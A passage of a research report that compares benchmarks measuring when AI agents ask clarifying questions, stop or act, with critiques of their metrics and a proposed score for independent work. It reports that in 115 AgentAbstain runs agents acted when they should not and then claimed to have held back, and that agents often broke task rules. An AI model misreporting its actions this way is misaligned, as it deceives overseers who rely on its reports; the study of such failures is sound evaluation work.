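To compare the time lost with each agent, suppose that a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time and always settles the gap. If the agent doesn't ask about a gap, it guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to fix, so each missed gap adds an average of 30 minutes. The total is 40 × 5 + 14 × 30 = 620 minutes for Agent A and 40 × 5 + 30 × 30 = 1,100 minutes for Agent B. In the last column of the table, a question takes 15 minutes instead of 5.

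| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost at 5 minutes per question | Cost at 15 minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 80% | 620 | 1,020 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 44% | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Always asks | 50% | 100% | 67% | 500 | 1,500 |
| Never asks | – | 0% | 0% | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Agent B asks about complete and incomplete tasks at the same rate, so it is effectively choosing at random when to ask. At 15 minutes per question, it does no better than an agent that never asks.

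The agent with the best F1 can take more time overall than one with a lower score. If a question takes less than 7 minutes, always asking takes less time than using Agent A, because the needless questions take less time than Agent A's missed gaps. F1 leaves out how much time questions and mistakes take, so a test should report precision and recall separately and let developers apply their own time estimates.

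### Penalties for needless and missed questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 as its main score. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent can't find or reasonably guess. If an agent recovers four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its F1 is 14.5%.

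Many of the blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. This is strong evidence against making agents ask all their questions at the start.

The table combines both kinds of task for six of the ten models on the leaderboard.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | pass@3 |
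|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |

Kimi and Gemini have almost the same F1 score. Kimi's questions were usually relevant, but it asked too few. Gemini found more of the gaps but also asked more irrelevant questions.

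The success rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent had an independent 53% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 8% of attempts. Small improvements in recall can therefore produce large gains in success.

HiL-Bench penalises irrelevant questions, but every task in it is incomplete, so it can't show whether an agent would ask unnecessary questions when its instructions are complete. As written, its precision formula also counts a repeated question about a real blocker as relevant, so repeating questions could raise precision. Trinh and colleagues avoid this when they use the benchmark for training, by giving 0.3 points for a useful question and subtracting 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way asked better questions and completed more tasks.

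Paired tasks test whether an agent can tell when to act and when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it shouldn't. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always stops. An agent that decides at random, acting with probability *p*, gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

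Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.4%. Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have and stopped on 65.4% of the others. Opus 4.7 was more cautious, carrying out 76.5% and stopping on 79.0%. Only two of the benchmark's eight categories are about missing or ambiguous information. Averaged over the models, scores were 51% for missing values and 39% for ambiguous actions, which fits the suggestion by Pu and colleagues that vague wording is harder to notice than an omission.

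AgentAbstain counts either a refusal or a clarifying question as a correct way to stop, so it is a good test of whether an agent stops when it should but a poor test of whether it asks for the right detail.

### Counting turns

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, also measure how quickly an agent gets its answers. They made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Their main measures are:

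- **Key Question Coverage:** the share of the user's important intentions that the agent's questions cover.
- **Missing Premises Recall:** the share of missing requirements the agent has clarified by the end of the conversation.
- **Average Turns to Clarify:** the average turn in which the agent clarified a requirement, counting only those it did clarify.

GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.40, but the turn count is misleading by itself. An agent that clarifies one of four requirements in the first turn and then stops scores 1. An agent that clarifies all four, one per turn, does a much better job but scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Li, Wu and Chang therefore also report Efficiency-Adjusted Recall, which combines speed with completeness.

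Counting turns also favours long messages, because ten questions sent together take one turn. HiL-Bench discourages them by crediting a message with at most one blocker, even if the message asks clearly about three. An agent that sends the user a numbered list of questions would do well on ClarEval's turn count and badly on HiL-Bench's recall. A better measure of effort would be the time people take to answer, which neither benchmark records.

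### Clarification and working software

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. They adapted 100 tasks from software commissions worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance site Upwork. The agent starts with an incomplete request, then questions a simulated client until it is ready to build the software.

The researchers then make two copies of the conversation. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, with half credit for partly correct answers. Because the copies are separate, the agent can't use these questions as hints about what to build.

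| Model | Tasks passed | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Models that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But only nine models were tested, and the correlation could largely reflect general ability, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. The top three models are also too close to rank confidently on 100 tasks.

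Li and colleagues provide better evidence that information itself matters by running two models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions closed more than half of the gap between the lowest and highest pass rates for each model, but both stopped asking too soon. Across all nine models, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements by the time the agent stopped.

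Agents sometimes understood a requirement but failed to implement it. In one task, Luna correctly answered that malformed data should cause an error, but its program first converted the data into a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid one, so the error never appeared. Models' software passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time when they answered a question about the requirement correctly, compared with 34% to 68% when they answered incorrectly.

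In another experiment, Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash could keep asking questions while they wrote the software. Luna passed only 26% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. These results suggest that letting an agent work before its questions are settled is seriously risky. But these agents could also write code that depended on the missing answers, so the results don't rule out doing independent work first.

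SWE-Clar tells its agents to clarify important details and doesn't penalise extra questions. It therefore tests how well they ask questions and use the answers, but not whether they recognise when they don't need to ask.

### What clearer instructions would change

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues also estimated how answers to the agents' questions would have affected whether the agents finished a task and whether they obeyed its rules. The table averages their results for ambiguous and missing information.

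| What was unclear | Finished, as observed | Finished, if questions had answers | Obeyed the rules, as observed | Obeyed the rules, if questions had answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19.9% | 35.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Context | 25.7% | 33.7% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Constraints | 74.9% | 76.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% |

Answers would mostly have helped agents finish more work. When constraints were unclear, answers would have reduced the share of runs that finished the job but broke a rule only slightly, from about 58% to 56%.

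Clearer instructions can prevent violations. When agents had complete instructions from the start, only about 0.5% of runs finished the job but broke a rule. The estimated benefit of answering agents' questions is small because they rarely asked about constraints. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents asked in only an estimated 4% of runs, assuming the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. It is therefore safer for users to state important limits at the start than to rely on the agent to ask.

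AM-Bench also shows why a test should repeat each task. Across the six kinds of gap, agents in the Codex harness were more likely than those in NullClaw to succeed at least once in three attempts (36.1% against 28.1%), but less likely to succeed in all three (9.7% against 12.1%). The second measure matters more to a user who gives an instruction once and needs the result to be right.

### How far the tests resemble real use

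The missing details in these tests are mostly artificial. LHAW favours details that are important and hard to guess, while HiL-Bench rejects any detail an experienced developer could guess. Both choices make guessing look worse than it is on ordinary requests, where the missing detail is often obvious. Li, Wu and Chang had two experts rate how natural 50 of their ambiguous requests sounded compared with real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The averages were 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference. Even if the requests sound natural, people may not leave out the same details as a language model does.

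SWE-Clar is closer to real use because its requirements come from actual conversations between clients and freelancers. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients sometimes changed their minds, but the benchmark gives the simulated client the final requirements from the start, so it doesn't test how an agent would handle a change.

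Simulated users are usually too helpful. They reply at once, have the full instruction and never get tired of questions. A real user may be asleep, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. HiL-Bench's simulated user is also unrealistic because it answers "irrelevant question" when a question doesn't match a listed blocker, which tells the agent that it can safely ignore that detail. A real user who had forgotten a requirement might give the same impression by mistake.

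Simulated users make mistakes too. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them and flagged 561 of 4,418 for revision. About 300 of those first drafts were wrong, so at least 7% of all replies would have misled the agent without the check. Around 58 of the 561 were still wrong after revision. If a test doesn't check its simulated user's replies, an agent may score lower for following a wrong one.

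Language model judges also need checking. When Trinh and colleagues compared their question judge with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. Its rejection of the other relevant questions lowered both the precision and recall scores of the agents that had asked them.

A judge that reads only the agent's final message can miss a much worse failure, in which the agent acts when it should not and then claims to have held back. This happened in 115 of AgentAbstain's runs. These runs would have earned credit on the message alone, but Liu and colleagues also checked the record of tool calls and caught 98 of them. Tests should use records of what the agent did wherever they can, and leave judges to assess things like the wording of a question.

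Developers could make simulated users more realistic by delaying some replies, leaving some questions unanswered and having them occasionally say "I don't know" or correct an earlier answer. They would still need a smaller test with people to find out how annoying the questions are and whether real users answer as clearly as simulated ones.

### Giving credit for independent work

None of these benchmarks specifically gives credit for independent work that an agent finishes before it gets an answer. LHAW's partial-progress score includes such work but doesn't record when the agent did it or whether it depended on a guess. In SWE-Clar's standard test, agents can't build anything until the questions are over. In HiL-Bench, agents have to explore before they can find many of the gaps, but the benchmark scores only their questions and the final result. In AgentAbstain, an agent that does safe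 preparation and then stops without explaining why gets no credit. ClarEval has no work to do between questions, and DiscoBench's chains of search questions and the DevOps benchmark's single actions leave little room for it.

In a test with delayed replies, suppose the agent had time to finish *n* independent steps before the answer came and finished *a* of them. Suppose also that *m* steps depended on the answer and that it carried out *d* of them on a guess. A simple score would be

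*W* = (*a*/*n*) × (1 − *d*/*m*).

Suppose the sales report has four independent steps, such as copying the records and laying out the page, and three dependent ones: assigning each sale to a day, adding up the totals and e-mailing the managers. The figures below are invented.

| What the agent does before the reply | Independent steps finished | Dependent steps taken on a guess | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
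| Waits | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Guesses and finishes the report | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Does most of the independent work | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Does all the independent work and assigns sales to days using UTC | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |

Multiplying the two parts keeps an agent from scoring well by doing nothing or by doing everything. The score should also be 0 if the agent takes a dependent step that it can't undo, such as sending the e-mail. Calculating the totals under all three time-zone rules shouldn't count as a guess, because the user's answer only determines which version to keep.

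Deciding which steps don't depend on the user's answer is the hard part. The test's designers could complete each task with several different answers and see which steps stay the same, but an agent may divide the work differently than they expected. A more flexible method would copy the agent's files when the reply is due, give each copy a different answer and let the agent finish all of them. Work that the agent keeps in every copy was independent of the answer. This would take several times as much computing, and the designers would have to check that the agent kept the work because it was still correct, rather than because the agent ignored the answer.

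As in training, the delay before the user replies should vary, and in some runs the user should never reply. Those runs could also test whether the agent reports the assumption it used to finish, or stops before a step that needs the user's approval.
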